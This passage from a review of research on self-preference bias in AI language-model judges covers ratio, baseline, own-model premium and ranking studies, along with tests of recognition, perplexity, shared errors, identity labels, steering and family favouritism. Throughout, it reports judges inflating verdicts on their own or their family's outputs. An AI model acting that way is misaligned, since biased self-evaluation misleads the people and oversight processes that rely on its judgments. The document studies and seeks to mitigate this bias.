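
A judge that wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. A judge without self-preference should have a ratio of about 1, however lenient it is.

The study tested twelve judges. On IFEval, which has simple requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas", the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. On LiveCodeBench, where each requirement was a test that a program had to pass, most judges had ratios clearly above 1. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for the open model GPT-oss-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5.

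GPT-5's ratio of 20 may overstate its self-preference. GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly, so it rarely passed faulty code from any model, and dividing by a very small number gives a large ratio. Its own failures were probably also harder to spot than those of weaker models, since it had missed them when it wrote the code. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty and for the judge's accuracy, but the ratio of 20 is not corrected for either.

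They also tested the judges on HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations with more than 48,000 requirements, many of them subjective. There were no correct verdicts to compare against, so they used the majority vote of five large judges. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.54. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest, 0.71, and was harder on its own failures than on those of other models. Self-preference changed a model's overall score by as much as 10 points. However, all five judges in the vote, including Maverick, were also being tested. A judge that helps set the standard will deviate from it less, so these figures probably understate the bias.

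Guey and Bougault (2026) also used an automatic checker, in a test where models revised answers to meet exact instructions. They found no self-preference in models from four mid-tier families but could not rule out effects smaller than 13 points, as Żatuchin (2026) reports in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. Many of the effects in other studies would be too small for such a test to detect.

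### Pairs of equal quality

An unbiased judge choosing between its own text and an equally good one should pick its own about half the time, and any consistent departure from that is bias. Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 judges pairs of equal quality. According to Żatuchin, eight judges favoured their own text, nine favoured the other text, and three favoured neither. Averaging over the judges would hide most of this bias, because the positive and negative biases would largely cancel out.

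Researchers can also match texts by their faults. Suppose buyers think model B's valve proposal is better than model A's, but A, acting as judge, prefers its own. A might be favouring itself or just be bad at judging valve proposals. To find out which, the tester replaces A's proposal with one by a third model, C, that buyers also consider worse than B's. If A prefers C's proposal to B's as often as it preferred its own, A's poor judgment explains the preference without any self-favouritism.

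Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, applied this test to four earlier studies, including the one by Chen, Wei and colleagues and the one by Chen, Wang and colleagues. They looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and calculated

excess = P(judge votes for its own inferior answer) − P(judge votes for another model's inferior answer),

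with the same question and the same better rival both times. On MATH500, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers 34.1%, an excess of 20 points. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 32.9%, but gave other models' wrong answers even more, so its excess was −4.7 points.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this baseline. The paper's abstract seems to say the opposite about the remaining 89.6%, but the body of the paper makes clear that the baseline explains it. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. Much of what the earlier figures counted as self-preference was ordinary error, such as guessing, which would have occurred whoever had written the answer.

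The test reversed some results on the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used to link self-preference to self-recognition. GPT-4 seems to have rated its own weak summaries lower than other models' weak summaries. With GPT-5 deciding which summaries were better, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a vote of 49.2% on CNN/DailyMail and 47.2% on XSUM, compared with 67.0% and 70.0% for other models' inferior summaries.

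This reversal is less certain than it looks, because "inferior" covers both slightly and much worse summaries. If the other models' inferior summaries were slightly worse and GPT-4's were much worse, GPT-4 was right to treat them differently. A similar problem arises in mathematics, where two answers can be wrong in different ways. When Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the results were similar but less precise. This check holds the judge's beliefs about the answer constant, leaving style and reasoning as the main differences.

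### The own-model premium

The remaining approach has several judges rate the same text, including the model that wrote it. The tester checks whether that model rates the text higher than the other judges do. This needs no gold standard, because the text's quality is the same for every judge.

Suppose models A, B and C each write valve proposals. Each model then acts as a judge and chooses, again and again, between a model's proposal and one by a sales manager. Let y be the share of comparisons in which judge j chooses the proposal by writer i. Żatuchin breaks it into

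yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ × [1 if i = j, otherwise 0] + noise.

The overall average is μ. The writer effect aᵢ is how much better writer i's text does than the average writer's, across all judges. The judge effect bⱼ is how much more often judge j picks model-written text than the average judge does, whichever model wrote it. The own-model premium γ is what remains after these three terms when a model judges its own text.

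When every model judges every model, γ is easy to calculate. The writer effects are measured from the average, so they add up to zero, and so do the judge effects. Each writer and each judge appears exactly once on the diagonal of the table, where models judge themselves. The effects therefore cancel, and the diagonal averages μ + γ. In the other cells, each writer and each judge appears equally often, so the effects cancel again and the average is μ. Subtracting one average from the other gives

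γ = average of the diagonal − average of all other cells.

Here is an invented example, with writers in rows and judges in columns:

| Writer | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The diagonal cells, where each judge evaluates its own proposals, average (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.633. The other six cells average 0.533, so the self-preference premium is 0.10. Judge C favours its own text in that it chooses it more often than the other judges do. But it still chooses A's proposals 70% of the time and its own only 50%, because its self-preference is too small to offset the difference in quality between them.

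Simply comparing how often a judge chooses its own proposals with how often it chooses other models' would be misleading. Judge A chooses its own 80% of the time and the other two models' 45% of the time on average, a gap of 35 points, while judge C's gap is −10 points. This measure would make judge A look very biased and judge C look biased against itself, although each adds the same 10 points to its own work. General leniency doesn't affect the premium either. If judge B chose every model's proposals 5 points more often, both averages would rise by the same 1.7 points.

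A premium of 0.10 could be due to chance. To test this, Żatuchin shuffles which judge counts as each writer's own model and recalculates γ for every possible arrangement. With three models there are only six arrangements, so even the strongest possible result has a one in six probability of arising by chance. With five models there are 120. Adding models also helps more than adding comparisons, because cells vary for reasons that repetition doesn't average out. Żatuchin estimates that a study with five models and 200 comparisons per cell would detect a premium of 0.05 about 66% of the time. Using 1,000 comparisons would increase this to 81%, and using ten models would increase it to 92%. In older data on products, research papers and films, Żatuchin found no detectable premium.

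The premium shows that a judge differs from the others, but not that the judge is wrong. Suppose A knows about a new safety standard for valves that B and C don't know about. A's proposals will cite the standard, and A will reward them for this when judging. This would appear in the table as a premium, even though A is the only judge that is right.

### The medical study

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of this kind. It used eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Each model answered 620 questions that American physicians had asked about real cases. Each model then scored all eight answers to every question from 0 to 5 on five criteria and ranked them from best to worst. The answers were anonymised and shown in random order.

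For each answer, Ansari and colleagues took

rank bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the answer's own model.

First place is rank 1, so a positive number means that the judge placed its own answer higher than the outsiders did. Averaged over all eight models, this is the own-model premium in units of rank. It came to 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26), and every judge had a positive figure. They also compared scores in the same way, and counted how often each judge ranked its own answer above a rival's:

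| Judge | Rank bias (places) | Score bias (0–5 scale) | Own answer ranked above a rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
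| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's win rate implies that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. The win rate alone is misleading because a model can rank its own answers low and still favour them. The two Qwen models usually ranked their own answers below their rivals', but the outside judges ranked those answers even lower.

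GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the outsiders did, yet ranked them higher, probably because it scores all answers strictly. A single judge's score bias includes its general leniency or strictness, but this cancels out in the average over all eight judges, as it does in the 3×3 table. That average is +0.17 points, so the scores also show a premium.

When a judge ranks its own answer higher, it must rank others lower, which adds a seventh to the pooled rank figure. Without this effect, the judges raised their own answers by about 1.07 places. An answer already near the top also has little room to rise. The outside judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so its rank bias could have been at most about 1.0, and it was 0.97. Opus's underlying self-preference could therefore be as strong as Sol's.

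The bias persisted under several changes to the test. Without the five criteria, the pooled bias on 100 questions was 1.26 places. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced it by only 0.09. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and did not clearly depend on the length of the conversation. Qwen 3.5 122B's consultations were the best of the eight models' after two turns and the worst after eight turns. Its win rate for its own work fell from 73% to 30%, but its rank bias stayed positive throughout.

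The study's main gap is that physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so when Sol ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank it fifth, nobody yet knows which ranking a doctor would support. Each model also answered each question only once. But better-than-average answers can't justify all eight models rating their own answers above the consensus, because the comparison removes overall quality. Each model would have to be right about particular merits that the other judges missed.

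### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of self-preference differ partly because they use different units. In the medical study, the same judgments show a bias of 1.22 places in the ranking, or 17% of the seven places an answer can move, and 0.17 points in the scores, or about 3% of the five-point scale. Over five criteria, 0.17 points adds up to 0.85 on a 25-point total, and the five models in the middle of the ranking were within 1.24 points of each other. Both figures are correct, because a small change in scores can reorder most of the answers when they are this close.

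Studies also count different cases. Roytburg and colleagues show how the pieces fit together:

overall bias = (1 − w) × L − w × (1 − W).

In this formula, w is how often the judge's answer is better, L is how often the judge votes for its own answer when it is worse, and W is how often it does so when it is better. The first part covers votes the judge wrongly gives itself, and the second covers votes it wrongly gives the other answer. Suppose w is 50%, L is 25% and W is 79%. The judge wrongly favours itself in a quarter of the cases where it should lose, but its overall bias is only 2 points because it also votes against itself in 21% of the cases where it should win. The DBG score measures overall bias, while the harmful rate measures only L, so the same judge can look nearly unbiased in a study that uses the first and clearly biased in a study that uses the second.

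Even studies of the same quantity can report different values. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 72B favoured its own wrong answers on MATH500 86% of the time, but Roytburg and colleagues started from 54.1% for the same model and task. One difference is that Chen, Wei and colleagues counted final verdicts, while Roytburg and colleagues averaged the probabilities behind the verdicts. A judge that is 60% confident in its own answer every time would score 100% on the first measure and 60% on the second.

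The judging format also affects self-preference. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much more of it when judges compared two answers directly than when they scored answers one at a time or checked them against a list. Models are also generally better at recognising their own text in direct comparisons. The type of task has less consistent effects. Most judges in the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues favoured themselves more on open-ended questions than on summaries, but Ansari and colleagues found no clear difference between medical specialties.

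The size of self-preference may depend most on which model is judging. In the medical study, the most biased judge had nine times the rank bias of the least biased, and other studies include judges that mark their own work down. An average across models therefore depends heavily on which ones a researcher tests.

### Whether stronger models are less biased

Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are fairer judges. They compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, each judging its own answers against Llama 3.1 70B's. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.1.

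But a very small model may be guessing. Suppose the gold judges prefer its answers to Llama's only 8% of the time, and it picks every verdict at random. Its overall bias would be 0.92 × 0.5 − 0.08 × 0.5, or 42 percentage points, even with no self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the answers that Chen, Wang and colleagues had released, comparing each model's votes for its own inferior answers with its votes for other models' inferior answers. The smallest Qwen model gave its own a vote of 49.8% and the others 50.0%, a difference of −0.2 percentage points. The difference was 4.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.2 for the 14-billion one and 11.9 for the 32-billion one. This suggests that, after allowing for poor judgment, larger models favour their own inferior answers more, which is the reverse of the original trend.

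This trend is not universal. Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 23.3 points on MMLU but −3.8 on MATH500. Larger models also have fewer inferior answers to favour. The 20-point excess for Qwen2.5 72B on MATH500 comes from 20 problems, so it represents about four votes.

More reasoning does not reliably reduce self-preference either. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their baseline, the results were mixed, and some Qwen models became more biased. Pombal and colleagues saw no improvement from greater reasoning effort on IFEval. In tests by Chen, Wang and colleagues, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 32B had a DBG score of 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary version.

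Among the newest models in the medical study, those that wrote the weakest answers had fairly small rank biases. The two GPT models had the largest biases but did not write the best answers. The ceiling on Claude Opus 5's figure makes it hard to say more about how bias relates to ability. A stronger judge usually makes fewer mistakes and so has fewer chances to favour itself wrongly, but there is little evidence that it is more impartial when it has the chance.

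The main results are below. The effects are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared from row to row.

| Study | Control for quality | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Majority vote of three outside models | Own win rate too high by 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 2.1 for the 14B one |
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Human scores | About 0.02 where most average scores are 0.90–1; positive for GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, negative for Llama 3 8B |
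| Chen, Wei and colleagues | Checkable answers | Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answer over a right one 86% of the time on MATH500 |
| Pombal and colleagues | Checkable requirements, compared with errors about unrelated models | Ratios of 0.98 to 1.47 on IFEval and 0.83 to 20.2 on LiveCodeBench |
| Guey and Bougault, as reported by Żatuchin | Automatic checker | None found; effects under 13 points not excluded |
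| Yang and colleagues, as reported by Żatuchin | Pairs of equal quality | Of 20 judges, eight positive and nine negative |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Another model's equally wrong or inferior answer | 10.4% of apparent self-preference remained |
| Ansari and colleagues | Same answer ranked by outside judges | Own answer 1.22 places higher out of eight |

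## Why judges favour their own text

Suppose model A, judging proposals for the pump maker, ranks its own above one by model B that experienced buyers consider equally good. A may have recognised its own work and favoured it. It may have found the wording familiar and mistaken that for quality. The proposal may contain an error that A also believes, such as which steel resists salt water, so A marks it as correct. Or somebody may have told A, truthfully or not, that it wrote the proposal.

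Researchers try to tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. If A favours its own proposal because it recognises the text, the favouritism should disappear when A can no longer tell which proposal is its own. If A favours familiar wording, it should also favour a similarly worded proposal by another author. If A favours its proposal because both make the same mistake about steel, it should favour any proposal that repeats the mistake. If labels matter, A should favour a proposal falsely labelled as its own. Several of these explanations can be true of the same judge.

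### Training judges to recognise their own text

Panickssery and colleagues changed how well models recognise their own text and checked whether their self-preference changed too. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summary from a pair, using summaries of 500 news articles. They then tested the trained models on another 500 articles, asking which summary the model had written and, separately, which was better. Both models recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time after training. Across versions of the models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition.

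Any extra training might change a model's preferences, so Panickssery and colleagues also trained versions on unrelated tasks. Three of these concerned the length, number of vowels and reading difficulty of texts. In two others, the model learned to always answer "1" or to answer at random. These versions showed the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference as the ones trained on recognition. The researchers take this as evidence that the link is not a side effect of the recognition training. But the models may treat "which did you write?" and "which is better?" as nearly the same question, in which case anything that changes one answer will change the other.

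Results from the untrained models give some support to this second reading. The researchers measured how closely a model's confidence that it wrote a summary tracked its confidence that the summary was better, using Kendall's τ, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect match. On XSUM, τ was 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and 0.73 for Llama 2. But Llama 2 was barely better than chance at recognising its own summaries, so recognition can't explain why its two confidence levels matched so closely.

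Training might also have made the models write better, which would justify a stronger preference for their own work. Panickssery and colleagues therefore compared summaries by the trained and original versions, excluding runs in which training had damaged the writing. Evaluators gave the trained versions' summaries an average preference of 0.46, where 0.5 is neutral, so better writing doesn't explain the result. This comparison does not rule out the quality heuristic, under which a model labels as its own whichever summary it already rates higher. The researchers say the correlation does not prove that recognition causes self-preference.

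St. Amand and colleagues went further by training models to claim text they had not written. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B to recognise their own text, using small sets of examples. Each model then judged answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, ranking its own among those of the other models. After training on pairs of answers to everyday chatbot requests, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen 0.45 places higher. Training on single texts produced rises of only 0.14 and 0.37 places respectively, and most other kinds of training had weaker and less consistent effects.

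Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after five of the seven kinds of training. But when it chose between two texts, it picked its own 31 percentage points more often than before. St. Amand and colleagues suggest the result may be noise, or that such a small model may have trouble applying what it learned about two-way choices to a longer ranking.

They then trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify Qwen's text as its own. After this training, the judge moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places. They reasoned that training that only made the judge better at recognising style would not be expected to make it favour Qwen's text. Qwen, trained to identify the text of the larger GPT-OSS 120B as its own, moved that model's answers up by 0.33 places.

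So a judge can favour text it has been trained to call its own, even if it did not write it. It may do so because it identifies itself as the author, or because training rewarded GPT-OSS 20B for choosing text that reads like Qwen's and it kept doing so when the question changed to quality. One way to find out would be to train the judge to identify the same text as Qwen's and see whether it favours Qwen's answers as much.

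The experiments also provide little evidence about judges without such training, which may recognise their own text only weakly and may not connect authorship with quality. They do show that a small amount of training can create that connection. St. Amand and colleagues warn that developers could create it by accident when they train models on related tasks.

### Recognition in untrained judges

Pombal and colleagues looked for the same connection without training any models. They asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output, then calculated self-preference separately for the outputs each judge correctly claimed as its own and those it failed to claim. As before, the self-preference ratio compares how often a judge wrongly passes its own failing outputs with how often it wrongly passes those of unrelated models.

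| Benchmark | Own outputs the judge claimed | Own outputs it did not claim |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| IFEval (simple instructions) | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 1.01 | 0.78 |

The difference is large for programming, and Pombal and colleagues read it as support for the recognition explanation. But the quality heuristic could produce the same pattern in a judge with no self-preference. Suppose a judge passes 40% of faulty programs that look neat and 10% of those that look messy, whoever wrote them. If half of every model's faulty programs look neat, the judge passes 25% of each model's failures, and its overall ratio is 1. If it claims only the neat programs among its own, its ratio is 0.40/0.25, or 1.6, for those it claims and 0.10/0.25, or 0.4, for the rest.

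This objection applies if the researchers compared both groups with the same set of failures by other models, as their description suggests. A fairer test would compare the programs that a judge correctly identifies as its own with the programs by other models that it mistakes for its own.

### Familiar wording

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. They measure this with perplexity. If a text has T tokens and the model gives them the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_T, each based on the tokens before it, then

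perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T).

If a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. For a text with less expected wording and probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 10. Perplexity is usually lower for text the model wrote.

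The researchers used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with answers by two models and a human vote. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared the judges' choices with the human votes. Of the six judges they could analyse this way, four favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, all but two of the six chose their own answers about as often as other models'. Self-preference would then be a side effect of a general tendency to favour predictable text.

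The evidence is incomplete, however, because Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexity values for GPT-4, which had the highest self-preference score of the eight judges. That score may also be misleading. GPT-4 chose its own answer in 94.5% of the cases where people preferred that answer, but chose the rival's in only 42.5% of the cases where people preferred the rival's. The score is the difference between these rates, 0.52. Yet across all the same pairs, GPT-4 chose its own answers 89.9% of the time and people chose them 87.6% of the time, a difference of only 2.3 points. People usually preferred GPT-4's answers, and a judge that also usually prefers them, but disagrees with people about individual pairs, will get a high score.

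One of the four judges that strongly favoured predictable text, oasst-pythia-12b, slightly underrated its own answers, so favouring predictable text doesn't always lead to self-preference. The researchers also tested newer Llama models, whose judgements depended on perplexity more than people's did. But the dataset had no human votes on those models' own answers, so this part of the study could not measure their self-preference.

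If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the effect should disappear among texts a judge finds equally predictable. Pombal and colleagues tested this by sorting outputs into four groups by their perplexity for each judge. In the most predictable group, where most of a judge's own outputs fell, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61). It was 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to account for all the self-preference in programming. But the group held a quarter of all outputs, so a judge's own may still have been the most predictable ones in it.

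Length made a bigger difference. Across all twelve judges, the LiveCodeBench ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. Longer programs are probably harder to check, which gives any bias more chance to affect the verdict.

### Hiding authorship and shared beliefs

If recognition causes self-preference, disguising a judge's own text should reduce that preference. Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Five models each chose an option and explained their choice, then judged pairs of answers in which one was right and the other wrong. When the judge's own answer was wrong, recognising it correlated with preferring it at 0.63.

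The correlation could mean that judges favour their wrong answers because they recognise them. But if a judge still rates its wrong answer as correct, it could choose that answer because it seems better or because it resembles what the judge would write.

Mahbub and Feng first replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Human raters who compared 500 examples found the original and altered versions equally good. The judges became worse at recognising their own answers and chose the correct rival answer more often. Judges that had written neither answer changed their preferences much less when given the same altered answers, so a loss of quality is unlikely to explain the result. Rewriting programs in a different style, while making sure they still passed the same tests, had a similar effect on two Llama judges.

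The synonym test doesn't separate recognition from familiarity. Mahbub and Feng chose small word changes partly because these tend to raise a text's perplexity more for the model that wrote it than for other models. The judge's preference for its own answer may have weakened because the wording had become less predictable, with recognition playing no part.

The next test went further by having the judge rewrite the rival's answer in its own words, so that both answers were in the judge's style. The researchers expected self-preference to fall again, but both recognition and harmful self-preference rose. With the difference in style gone, the judges seem to have chosen the answer they agreed with. The rewriting may also have weakened the rival's answer, which would have made the judges more likely to choose their own.

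By this point the judge had written the wording of both answers, so it could no longer identify its original answer by style. Yet it picked that answer out more often than before, probably by going by the opinion the answer expressed. The recognition test therefore partly measures whether the judge agrees with an answer, so the correlation of 0.63 is weak evidence that recognising authorship causes the bias.

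A third test examined whether judges favour their own writing or their own answer. Each judge compared its own wrong option, explained by the rival, with the rival's correct option, explained by the judge. The three larger models moved towards the correct option when it came with their own explanation, while the two smaller ones moved towards their original wrong option. The explanation may therefore influence stronger judges more than the conclusion does, although a judge's own explanation may also be the most convincing to it.

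A judge that repeats its own mistakes can appear to favour its own text even if authorship plays no part. Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5's verdicts on programming tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own programs about 5.5 times as often as Claude's. But if GPT-5 misinterpreted a problem when writing its program, it would probably misinterpret it again when judging, while Claude may have failed for a different reason that GPT-5 could detect. Comparing GPT-5's verdicts on its own program and on another model's program with the same mistake would help to distinguish favouritism from repeated error. Roytburg and colleagues made this kind of comparison with mathematics answers.

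Some mistakes also get past judges from other families. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5 as the judge with a majority vote of five models, including GPT-5, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20.2 to 4.2. The remaining excess suggests that other judges also find GPT-5's errors harder to spot. The five judges agreed more than expected by chance about tests that every model had failed, so they tended to pass the same faulty work.

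Finally, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task with no right answers. Ten models each chose 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence story ideas, and repeated the task 30 times. The selections reflected each model's taste but contained none of its prose. A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so the tastes were distinct.

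The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. A judge like that can overrate its own weak selections just because it overrates all weak ones.

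The judges differed widely. Some scored their own selections higher and others lower, which averaged out to nearly zero. A shared taste in content wasn't enough to make the judges favour themselves overall, so wording and shared mistakes are more likely sources of self-preference in ordinary blind tests.

### Changing the judge's activations

Another approach is to change the judge instead of the text. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three outside models decided which summary was better, and their verdicts divided Llama's votes into unjustified votes for itself, justified votes for itself, and correct votes for GPT-3.5.

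The researchers then looked for directions in Llama's activations that separated biased votes from unbiased ones, and pushed the activations along them while the model judged. They found these directions either by averaging the activations for each kind of vote and taking the difference, or by searching for the push that best reversed biased votes. For comparison, they tried a prompt that warned the judge about self-preference, and extra training on preferred and rejected verdicts. The table gives the share of votes that each method reversed. The two pushes in the table were derived from tests that hid authorship.

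| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Extra training | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Push found by averaging | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Push found by searching | 97% | 47% | 50% |

A perfect method would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the others. The push found by averaging reversed nearly all the unjustified votes, but also most of the justified ones. If Llama cast 100 votes for its own summaries, 60 justified and 40 not, the push would correct about 39 votes and wrongly reverse about 52, leaving the judge less accurate on these pairs.

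This push seems to have made Llama vote against its own summaries in general, and it did not isolate the unfair part of its preference. That part may have no separate representation in the model, or it may involve several directions at once, as Barzdukas and colleagues suggest. The experiment covers only one small judge and one rival, so the direction might represent a preference for GPT-3.5's style. It also doesn't show whether Llama's sense of authorship was involved. Researchers could test this by pushing on the direction that Ackerman and Panickssery linked to claims of authorship and checking whether the judge's preferences change with its claims.

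### Identity labels

Labels allow a cleaner test, because a tester can change the stated author without changing the text. Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary falsely labelled as their own. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on either dataset.

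Chae and colleagues ran a larger test with their story selections. For each judge, they formed 40 pairs of one selection by the judge and one by another model, which the judge had scored about equally without knowing their source. They then showed the judge each selection separately, labelled sometimes as "your own selection" and sometimes as the work of "another language model". The labels didn't include model names, so a model's reputation could not affect the scores.

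All ten judges gave higher average scores to selections labelled as their own. Scores averaged about 4.9 out of 7 with the "own" label and 4.5 with the "other" label, and it hardly mattered who had really made the selection. Compared with the blind scores, the "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them. So a judge can favour a selection it didn't make if it accepts a label saying it did.

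Chae and colleagues describe an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which three commercial judges scored blog posts under true and false model names. The name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, whichever model was judging. The models' reputations alone may therefore explain why Claude seemed to favour itself and Gemini seemed to mark itself down.

Researchers can also change which model an LLM identifies itself as. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of good and bad words, such as "wonderful" and "terrible", and asked them to write one of two model names after each. On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o matched its own name with good words and its rivals' names with bad ones almost every time. The preference disappeared when the researchers used the programming interface, where GPT-4o had no system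 prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) identifying it. They then added a line to the system prompt that told GPT-4o, truthfully or falsely, which model it was.

| What GPT-4o was told | Answers favouring GPT over Gemini | Answers favouring GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| That it was ChatGPT | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| That it was the rival model | 0.2% | 0.4% |

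Gemini 2.0 Flash also switched its preference when told it was Claude, but was roughly neutral when told it was GPT. Both models even favoured "Kingo", a model the researchers had invented, when told they were Kingo. Since Kingo didn't exist, its reputation can't explain this.

Lehr and colleagues argue that the models were not just reacting to a name or playing a role. Telling the models "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference for GPT, and asking them to be neutral made little difference. The first result is good evidence against the idea that any mention of a name is enough. The second is weaker evidence, because a model can follow an instruction to be neutral and still play the part of ChatGPT.

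The effect also appeared, although it was smaller, in more realistic decisions that did not involve a model grading its own text. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot at 4.77 out of 7 if the chatbot ran on GPT and 4.61 if it ran on Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it rated the GPT version at 4.57 and the Gemini version at 5.12. In 20 of 24 such comparisons, which also covered job candidates and security software, the two tested models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity.

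Most tests of self-preference hide authorship, so labels can't directly explain the results. But a judge might recognise its own text and treat it as if it were labelled. The size of this effect depends on how well the judge recognises its text. In the earlier example of weak recognition, a model claimed its own texts only 8 percentage points more often than other models' texts. The label in the story test was worth about 0.4 points out of 7. If claiming a text had the same effect, the judge would favour its own texts by only about 0.03 points (0.08 × 0.4).

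The medical study by Ansari and colleagues also suggests that knowing the author matters less than the label experiments might imply. The bias fell slightly when judges were told who had written each answer. It should have risen if judges favoured answers they recognised as their own but often failed to recognise them. The judges may have been favouring something in the answers themselves, or they may have compensated for bias once the names were shown.

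## Preference for related models and for machine-written text

A judge that ranks its own model's text too high may be favouring that model alone, every model in its family, or anything that sounds machine-written. Suppose model A is the judge and wrote five of the forty valve proposals. A smaller model from the same developer wrote another five, unrelated models wrote twenty, and people wrote ten. A preference for A's text would help five suppliers, a preference for its family would help ten, and a preference for machine-written text would help thirty, at the expense of the ten who wrote their own proposals.

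The pump maker could avoid A's favouritism towards its own family by using a judge from another developer, although that judge might favour models related to it. Changing the judge would not help if all models prefer machine-written text. That preference would also not be specific to copies. If the pump maker's agent conceded more to any counterpart whose messages seemed machine-written, it would concede as much to an agent running model B as to a copy of itself.

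### Favour within a family

A test of the family effect must exclude the judge's own text, because otherwise self-preference could produce the whole result. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, set out to do this with four families of open-weight models. For 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared the answers of every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. They counted a pair as a tie if the judge's choice changed with the order.

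They then extended the own-model premium to families by comparing the support a family's answers got from that family's judge with the support the same answers got from the other three judges.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
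| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 (before rounding) |

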